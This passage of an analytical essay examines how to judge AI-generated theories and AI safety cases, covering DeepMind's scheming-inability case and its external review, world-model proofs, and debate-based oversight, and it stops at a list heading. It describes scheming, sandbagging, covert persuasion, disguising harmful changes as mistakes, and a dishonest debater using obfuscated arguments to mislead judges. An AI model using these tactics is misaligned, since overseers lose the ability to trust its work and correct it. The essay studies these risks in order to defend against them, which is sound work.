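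The starting probabilities matter too. The example assumed a 50 per cent chance that there were no rivals, which is generous. If that chance were 5 per cent, the better of the two searches would raise belief only from about 0.15 to 0.29. Tushar Menon has objected that the argument is significant only for someone who chooses implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities it needs are plausible in a successful research field.

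Dawid and colleagues had already suggested using the record of similar theories to estimate how many rivals a theory is likely to have. From the 1980s, for example, particle physicists saw no alternative to the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. They expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a Higgs particle, even though they didn't especially trust any one detailed model of it, and in 2012 it did. Several successes like this in a field give some reason to think that rivals are scarce there. An AI-generated theory in a new field has no such record, so Dawid's reply gives it little support.

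Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it cannot convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without direct evidence. This seems a less serious problem for someone who has to make a decision. Most people already count a long, honest, unsuccessful search for alternatives as some support for a theory, and they need to know how much support it provides.

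The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a more troubling objection in 2006. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the ones they held. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that carry heredity. His theory had rivals that he never considered. Stanford concludes that scientists today have probably also failed to think of alternatives, at least to their most fundamental theories.

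Older versions of this pessimism only listed successful theories that had turned out to be false. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's version as richer because it explains why science falls short. If Stanford is right, rivals are more common than scientists think and searches miss them more often, which changes two numbers in the calculation. The theorem still holds, but a failed search for rivals may give the theory almost no support.

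AI systems might reduce this problem by proposing theories that people have missed. But they learn mostly from what people have written, so they may miss rival theories for the same reasons people do. A reviewer can therefore give far more weight to a rival that an AI system finds than to its failure to find one.

### The dispute over string theory

String theory prompted much of this debate. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, whose direct effects would probably appear only at energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider.

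String theory's supporters can point to impressive indirect evidence. In the early 1970s, physicists were using the theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but it kept producing an unwanted massless particle. In 1974 some of them realised that this particle had the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity. A theory developed for another purpose had turned out to agree with Einstein's theory of gravity at low energies. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to calculate the entropy of certain idealised black holes, and got the value that physicists had already derived another way. Supporters add that no other theory describes gravity together with all the other forces.

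Critics such as Lee Smolin and Peter Woit reply that string theory has made no prediction that an experiment could refute. By a common estimate, it allows some 10⁵⁰⁰ different sets of physical laws, so it could fit a wide range of results. Smolin also complained that universities mostly hired string theorists, which left few people to look for alternatives. If he is right, physicists would probably have missed a rival theory even if one existed, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

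The two sides also disagree about what counts as a rival to string theory. Loop quantum gravity tries to describe gravity at the smallest scales but does not try to unify it with the other forces. It is a rival if the task is only to find a quantum theory of gravity. String theory has much less competition if the theory must also unify the forces, but nobody has shown that nature requires this unification. A reviewer who hears that an AI-generated theory has no alternatives should therefore ask what an alternative would have to do, and who set that requirement.

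### Two AI-assisted discoveries in the laboratory

Experiments have at least partly tested some recent AI-generated hypotheses. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed those to 20.

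One agent noticed that the DNA beside one enzyme's gene contained a long series of repeats. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. In the company's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART and report that each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long.

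Anyone with the DNA sequence can look for ART's repeats. Yoon and colleagues, all of Anthropic, report that the repeats appear as separate RNAs when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. But nobody has shown what ART does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes its function as unknown, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who was not involved, said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

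The repeats are in the DNA regardless of how many other enzymes the agents examined. But agents that search 200,000 enzymes for something interesting are quite likely to find one that looks like a famous discovery, so the resemblance to CRISPR is weak evidence of what ART does.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already made essentially the same finding. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the related RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. Anthropic says its AI found the data, from a 2022 experiment, unaided. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his claim that his group had analysed the same data.

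Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

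This dispute matters more for judging Claude than for judging ART. If Mestre is right about the dates, human researchers reached the same finding first. That makes the finding only somewhat more likely to be correct, because two analyses of one experiment could share any fault in the data. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which Claude finds the repeats by reading the DNA directly. These are good evidence of what Claude did during the search, but they can't show what was in its training data.

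Another Anthropic project, reported in November, included a clearer experimental test. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures that researchers discovered in rat cells in 1986, and nobody knows what they do. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), which follows a report by Science, says Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein. They found relatives in 29 large groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and in bacteriophages.

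If these relatives are vault proteins, they should assemble into vaults. The researchers put the candidates' genes into *E. coli* and purified fifteen of the resulting proteins. By the company's account, seven formed vault-like particles. The researchers also worked out the structure of one particle, from a bacteriophage, and found that it contained 96 copies of its protein, compared with 78 in a human vault. All fifteen proteins could have failed to form particles, so the experiment did test the prediction.

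Outside scientists were more impressed by the experiments than by the search. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas said that earlier work had already pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and phages, and that the advance was showing that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, said it was hard to divide the credit between Claude and the company's money. When Qubit reported the work, no independent experts had reviewed it. The seven particles are a good reason for another laboratory to repeat the experiment, but they don't help biologists choose among the many theories of what vaults are for.

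## Reviewing a safety argument

Safety arguments are harder to check than proofs or scientific theories because developers cannot safely run the decisive experiment. Anthropic's researchers could test their claim about vault proteins by making fifteen of them and looking at what formed. A developer who claims that an AI system will not cause serious harm has to rely on stand-in tests.

Engineers have written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants for decades, but that experience only partly applies to AI, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Aircraft designers start from a precise specification and know how each component should behave, so they can search systematically for ways it could fail. The developers of a language model train it to predict text and find out afterwards what it can do. They often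 have no agreed right answer to score it against, so they rely on expert opinion or on comparison with an older system that was also never certified. If a company builds on another company's model, that model may also change after the tests.

### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review by a team of outsiders. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

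By their account, DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth means getting around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness means that the model knows relevant facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The reviewers praise this inability argument for avoiding the harder task of proving that the model has good goals.

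DeepMind tested for both stealth and situational awareness, and its argument needs only one set of tests to be right. This also seems to give the argument a safety margin against errors in the tests, but not against a false first premise. A model that can cause severe harm without either ability could fail every test and still be dangerous.

### A standard that allows no credible doubt

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) arranges a safety case as a tree in which narrower claims support broader ones and evidence supports the narrowest. They want the narrower claims to guarantee the broader one wherever possible. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each of twelve hazards. That follows only if there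 are no other hazards, so the developer has to state this as a separate claim and give evidence for it.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a past disaster that involved no stealth.
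- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, Gemini might have done badly on the tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.
- An undercutting defeater shows that the conclusion might not follow even if the premises are true. For example, the bare model might lack an ability that it gains once engineers connect it to tools and a memory.

A case meets the standard when its authors have dealt with every identified doubt and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call this indefeasibility. Small doubts may remain if somebody has examined and knowingly accepted them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the framework as combining three perspectives: the argument for the claim, the search for defeaters, and a decision about any remaining doubts.

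Nobody can fully confirm that a case meets this standard, because reviewers who find no more doubts may still have missed some. In practice, meeting it means searching thoroughly, so a reader should ask who searched, for how long, and whether they stood to gain from finding a problem.

An older method expresses confidence by counting resolved defeaters, so resolving 18 out of 20 is written as 18|20. This leaves out how serious the other two are. The method would also be easy to abuse in an AI-generated case, since an AI system could invent hundreds of trivial defeaters and resolve them all.

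### Fixing the claim, the decision and the system

The reviewers first asked what decision the case was meant to support, but could not tell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case as if it were meant to support a decision to deploy the model. Some of their criticisms would be too harsh for a research paper, but anyone relying on the case to approve a deployment would need answers to them.

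The reviewers then tried to work out exactly what DeepMind was claiming. In its diagram, DeepMind says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while in the abstract it calls the model "almost certainly incapable", and most of the text is about severe harm through scheming. The claim in the diagram would also cover accidents, which the argument hardly discusses. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the argument depends on that assumption, but the paper describes the oversight only in general terms.

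The paper also doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than a billion dollars in losses, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties.

Next the reviewers needed a description of the system and its setting. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the "model" included tools, memory and safety monitors. The reviewers drew up their own list of eleven components, including the people who assign tasks and approve the results. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model.

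The other ten matter because they can supply what the model lacks. A model that is poor at working out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions. A memory store can carry facts from one session to the next. A series of actions that each look harmless can also be harmful together, without any monitor flagging them.

Finally, the reviewers asked how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind applied it to the model's immediate successors within four months. But the case depends on the model lacking planning and situational awareness, abilities that developers usually try to improve because they make an AI product more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what would invalidate it, such as a model update or a change in how staff use the system.

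### Listing the defeaters

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, questioned every element in it, and then criticised the other's work. Their published list has twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised itself. For example, DeepMind noted that AI agents act faster than people, that its comparisons with human performance used very few people, and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight.

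The other ten better show what outsiders add. Several concern assumptions DeepMind seems to have taken for granted, such as that a model has to work out its situation for itself. An outside search is therefore still needed even when a safety argument comes with a long and candid list of limitations.

Reviewers also need a record of what happened to each defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and proposes a standard card for keeping that record. The card lists the defeater's source, the reasons to take it seriously, the conditions it applies to, any action taken, the remaining risk and whether it is closed. In one example, the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A reviewer might dismiss that defeater for a drone that stays near the ground, and the card would show why to reopen it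 if the drone later flies higher.

The record should therefore include rejected defeaters too. This is especially important for AI systems, because a new tool or a larger memory can make an old objection relevant again. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using language models to suggest defeaters.

### Does severe harm require stealth?

The reviewers' most important challenge was to the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

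They then looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of 2 billion dollars or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. In both cases somebody had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, but neither disaster involved any great skill at hiding things.

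CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also object that both were accidents, whereas a scheming model has to get a deliberately harmful change past its overseers. But the model could disguise the change as an honest mistake, and CrowdStrike shows that one faulty change can cause severe harm. The objection is still partly right, because the model would have to know in advance which change would do the damage.

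In an appendix, the reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about 4.9 billion euros in 2008 after unauthorised trades by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel. This example answers the objection about accidents better, since Kerviel hid his trades on purpose. It is less clear that he lacked top human-level stealth, partly because DeepMind never defined that level precisely.

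A model may not need to scheme to cause severe harm. The reviewers describe an engineer who gives a coding agent too much access to a live system. The agent proposes a change that passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it. Under normal traffic, the change brings down a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines. To cause this harm, the agent needs only the ability to write code. DeepMind could keep its argument by narrowing the conclusion to deliberate harm under a specified system of oversight, but someone else would then have to make the safety argument for accidents.

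### Weighing the tests

A test result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that "passed N tests". That result is almost worthless as evidence if the testers ignored failures and kept testing until they had N passes, because an unreliable system would also eventually reach N passes. N passes with no failures are much better evidence.

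They describe a common measure of this kind of support. If C is the claim and E the evidence, the measure is

[P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)] / [P(E if C is true) + P(E if C is false)].

The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means the evidence hardly matters. Suppose a model without stealth has a 90 per cent chance of failing DeepMind's tests. If a model with stealth has only a 10 per cent chance of failing, the measure is 0.8, so failing is strong evidence that a model lacks stealth. But a model with stealth might fail because it is sandbagging, or because the tests leave out tools it would have in real use. If that raises its chance of failing to 60 per cent, the measure falls to 0.2.

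The reviewers used the same reasoning but gave their results in words, because they thought the probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real deployment. They rated the corresponding claims about situational awareness the same way.

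The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were informative. One required the model to cover up its own actions, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. Another test, in which the model tried to sway people's decisions, measured persuasion at least as much as stealth.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

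The two reviewers who did this work said it made them examine the evidence from new angles, but that the resulting grades were not directly useful. Numbers can still show how confident reviewers need to be in each part of a case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied seven parts of a case about cyberattacks, all of which had to hold. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, assuming the parts were independent.

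### Counter-cases and the remaining doubt

Listing defeaters one by one can leave a reviewer with many small complaints and no clear view of how they fit together. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that another team write a counter-case, an organised argument against the original claim. The second team has an easier job because one strong defeater is enough to defeat the claim. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. In each, they argue that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion that Gemini cannot cause severe harm, not that Gemini will cause such harm.

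Their first counter-case is about relying on tests. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but did nothing to rule it out. The reviewers add that safety engineers often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. If that means one failure per billion hours, a tester would need about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years, to be 95 per cent confident that the system met this standard. Running 10,000 copies of an AI system at once would reduce this to 34 years, but only if the test conditions matched real use.

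The second counter-case is about human oversight. People get tired, trust software that has worked well before, and cannot carefully read everything an AI system produces. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. Oversight may also become circular, since developers increasingly use AI systems to write the software that will monitor later AI systems.

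According to the third counter-case, testing a product is never enough on its own. Aviation regulators, for example, also look at how a company manages changes and trains its staff. A good test result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next unless somebody controls what changes between them.

The last step is to record the remaining doubts. DeepMind listed its doubts and said that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk should be accepted. The reviewers concluded that the case was incomplete. They did not estimate overall confidence, because they thought that was worth doing only for an argument without such gaps. This was sensible, since a percentage would have made the case look more complete than it was.

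### How far to trust the review

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. That helps offset the authors' bias towards their own conclusion, but a determined team could probably find gaps in any safety case. Many of the complaints are about format, such as missing definitions or evidence attached to a claim without an explanation. The points about the eleven tests and the need for stealth are much more serious, because they would matter whatever framework the reviewers had used. It would help to know how the same team would judge a safety case for a railway signalling system with a long record of safe operation.

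The review also suggests a way to start that takes less work. All six reviewers first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, which together covered many of the problems that the later analysis developed. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of them. A few experienced people reading separately for a day might therefore give a decision-maker much of the benefit of a full review. The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions before doing anything else.

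Nine named people wrote DeepMind's case, so the review is evidence about how this method works on a human-written argument. It doesn't show whether anyone has published an AI-written safety case and put it through a similar review. The same steps would apply to an AI-written case, but three of them would need more care.

DeepMind's authors volunteered half of the defeaters on the final list, but a reviewer should not count on an AI system to do the same if it has learned to get its arguments approved. The reviewer would also have to ask whether the system, or one like it, had helped to write the tests. An AI system could answer twenty defeaters with a completely new argument within hours, which might take the reviewers another four person-months to review. They could reasonably refuse to read a new version unless it marked every change and named the defeater that each change was meant to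 resolve.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It published a review of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe METR's reviews as the closest work to theirs, and say one difference was their own limited contact with the developer.

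Contact with the developer can spare a reviewer much guesswork. The DeepMind reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it could cause harm. A reviewer with access could also check whether the monitors work as the report claims. But such a reviewer depends on the company's cooperation, and outsiders cannot check conclusions that rest on confidential evidence. By contrast, anyone can repeat the DeepMind review using the published paper.

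A developer can get some of the benefits of both openness and confidentiality. The DeepMind reviewers recommend publishing the argument's structure, stating where confidential evidence exists and what it supports, and letting trusted reviewers see that evidence. Readers would then at least know which claims they were accepting on a reviewer's word.

### Proving safety from a world model

Some researchers want to rely much less on tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI safety with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

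The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check. The guarantee is that the system meets the specification *if the world behaves as the model describes*.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving within one metre of a person. In the world model, its sensors detect anyone within five metres, it takes one second and one metre to stop, and people move at no more than two metres a second. By the time the robot stops, the gap has shrunk by at most three metres, so at least two metres remain. The proof is correct, and Lean could check it, but someone who runs towards the robot at six metres a second will hit it before it stops.

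The same problem arose long before this proposal. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that programmers can verify ordinary software against a fixed, known model of the machine it runs on, as they had already done for seL4, the core of an operating system. But AI systems, and robots in particular, act in surroundings that their designers know only partly.

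Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reply to part of this objection. A world model can be inaccurate as long as its errors are on the safe side. The warehouse's model could set people's speed at 13 metres a second, faster than anyone has ever run, and the proof would then hold for every runner. But the robot would have to start braking whenever a person came within 15 metres, so in a busy warehouse it would hardly move.

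Being cautious about speed also doesn't protect a person who steps out from behind a shelf, because the model assumes that the sensors detect everyone in range. Conservative estimates can compensate for a quantity the modeller can't measure exactly, but not for something the modeller left out. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all of the system's future effects that are relevant to safety. For a general-purpose AI system, those include how people will react to what it writes, and no existing model of people comes close to covering that.

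They also reply that tests depend on strong assumptions of their own. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. This is true, and a world model has the advantage that its assumptions are written down, so a reviewer can challenge them. But people may forget that a proof based on the model holds only if those assumptions are true.

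The specification can be wrong too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, finds that automatic translations of safety rules into formal language are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. Tao's inequality had the same problem. According to the survey, the only approach with demonstrated use in real products is monitoring an agent's actions as it runs. This gives guarantees only for the next step or the next few. In one study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

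The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as director. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems for the programme because general models had improved faster than expected. The programme now concentrates on tools that, according to the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme's applications will move from physical systems with numerical safety guarantees towards cybersecurity.

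Cybersecurity is a more promising subject for proofs, since a computer is much easier to model than a warehouse full of people. Suppose a developer proved that the software confining an AI agent has no flaw that would let the agent escape. A reviewer could accept that part of the safety case after checking the specification and what it assumes about the hardware. The developer would still need other evidence about what the agent might do with its permitted access.

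## Using other AI systems as checkers

AI systems can write new arguments much faster than people can review them, so people will need AI help with checking too. Researchers call it scalable oversight when AI helps people judge work they could not judge unaided. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the hope behind one such method, debate, is that every answer people rely on will lead back to something a person fully understood, so that nobody has to defer much to the model.

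### From critique to debate

The simplest kind of help is a critique. One AI system points out a flaw in another's work, and a person confirms it. This works well when the critic finds a flaw, but if it finds none, a person can't confirm that nothing is wrong.

Decomposition splits a question that is too large for one person into smaller ones. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Beth Barnes describes how to train models this way. A first model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A second learns to imitate a person who can hand parts of a problem to the first. Repeating this gives a single model that does the work of a tree of people. She compares this with a debate about where to travel, in which two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal.

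Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems take opposite sides and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example about a large change to a company's software:

1. The first system writes the code and claims that it is correct.
2. The second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
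3. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
4. The second system disputes one step, where the function calls a library, a collection of code written by someone else.
5. The first system cites the library's documentation.
6. The second system replies that the company uses a different version from the one in the documentation.

A person can now settle the debate by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code. Training rewards the system that was right, so over many debates both systems should learn that they lose when they make false claims.

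Debate can greatly reduce the work of checking an argument. If every claim depends on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, but a debate follows only one path down to one of them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the board game Go. A single game follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but it is still evidence of which player is better.

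Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, when both debaters play as well as possible, debate can lead a person to the right answer even if the full argument is far too long to read. Their proof assumes that the person judges the last point correctly and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false sub-claim. Real AI systems can't always find it, which turned out to be a serious problem.

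### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found several ways to cheat and fixed most of them. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about how the debate has gone since.

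Researchers studying debate between AI systems could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A quick test shows that the claim is false but does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater splits the claim into two parts, saying that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none between X and its square root.

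The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but can't tell which. It disputes one, and the dishonest debater splits that claim's range in two again. If the honest debater has to guess every time, it has about a one in a million chance of still disputing a false claim after twenty rounds. If it guesses wrong in any round, the debate ends at a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

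Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

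A dishonest debater can pick a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false answer.

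Honest arguments are often long and have many necessary steps, so a judge who refused to believe any argument like that would often reject honest ones. One honest answer to a physics question had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim. If an argument has 100 necessary steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, there is a 37 per cent chance that they are all right.

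Experts often know things for reasons they can't turn into steps a layperson could check. They may have a concept that makes the answer obvious, and trust it because of long experience. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on debate only when an argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it.

### Prover-estimator debate

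Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each combination of true and false sub-claims. The prover then picks a sub-claim and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right.

The prover then splits that sub-claim, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these imply a different probability for the sub-claim from the one the estimator gave before, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference if it predicted the direction of the change, and loses points in the same proportion if it predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities. Later rounds are worth more points, so an honest prover can recover earlier losses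 once the estimator contradicts itself or the person.

For example, suppose the prover claims that the 600-digit number is prime and splits the possible factors into four ranges. The estimator can establish that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. It therefore gives the main claim a probability of zero and each range a 75 per cent chance of containing no factor. Suppose the prover then picks a range and says that 75 per cent is too low. If the prover can't find the factor either, it gains 0.25 points the three times in four that it is right and loses 0.75 the one time in four that it is wrong. On average it gains nothing, so an obfuscated argument doesn't help the prover when the estimator states its uncertainty accurately.

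Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator using a comparable amount of computation can keep the prover's average gain from lying close to zero. Their bound on that computation rises more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round, so each round can split a claim into only a few sub-claims. The proof shows only that such an estimator exists. It constructs one using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

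### Stable and fragile arguments

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to its own sub-claims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, suppose each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

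for every ε, however the errors are correlated. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument.

If a conclusion has three pieces of evidence and any two are enough to support it, at least two must fail to undermine it. In the worst case exactly two fail, which gives ρ = 1.5. If the conclusion needs all three, one failure is enough and ρ = 3. A six-level argument in which every claim depends on three others has 3⁶ = 729 claims at the bottom, and training needs roughly ρ⁶ debates before it gives a useful signal. That is about 11 debates when any two pieces are enough and 729 when all three are necessary. When all three are necessary, debate has no advantage over picking claims at the bottom at random.

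Heron's invented argument that Osprey is safe is fragile because it fails if any one of several assumptions is false. A mathematical proof is even more fragile, because it can have thousands of necessary steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical sub-claims and debate for the evidence.

The first version of their paper, from June 2025, defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found the mistake, corrected the definition and became co-authors of the revised paper in July 2026.

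Barnes commented on the original version under the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments, because stability rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate. She also doubted that the method solved her original examples. Jacob Pfau, of the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested that the result should matter to people who had worried about the problem, because unstable arguments now make debate less useful without making it unsafe. Barnes replied that people could always have been safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

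I think Barnes is right about what remains unsolved, but the new rules are an advance because a dishonest system no longer gains by making its arguments obscure. How much that helps depends on what a developer does when an honest argument fails. Delaying a release loses only time, but if the developer goes back to a less careful method, the safety of the debate itself hardly matters.

In the same discussion, Irving added that the two systems need roughly the same knowledge. A stronger prover might steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't defend against. This makes it harder to choose a checker. Two copies of one model meet Irving's condition, but they may make the same mistakes. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but it might also lack some of the prover's knowledge.

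### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their hypothetical AI agent does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and produces something like a research paper. Another version of the model then debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer resets the data centre after each run.

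Their argument has four main claims:

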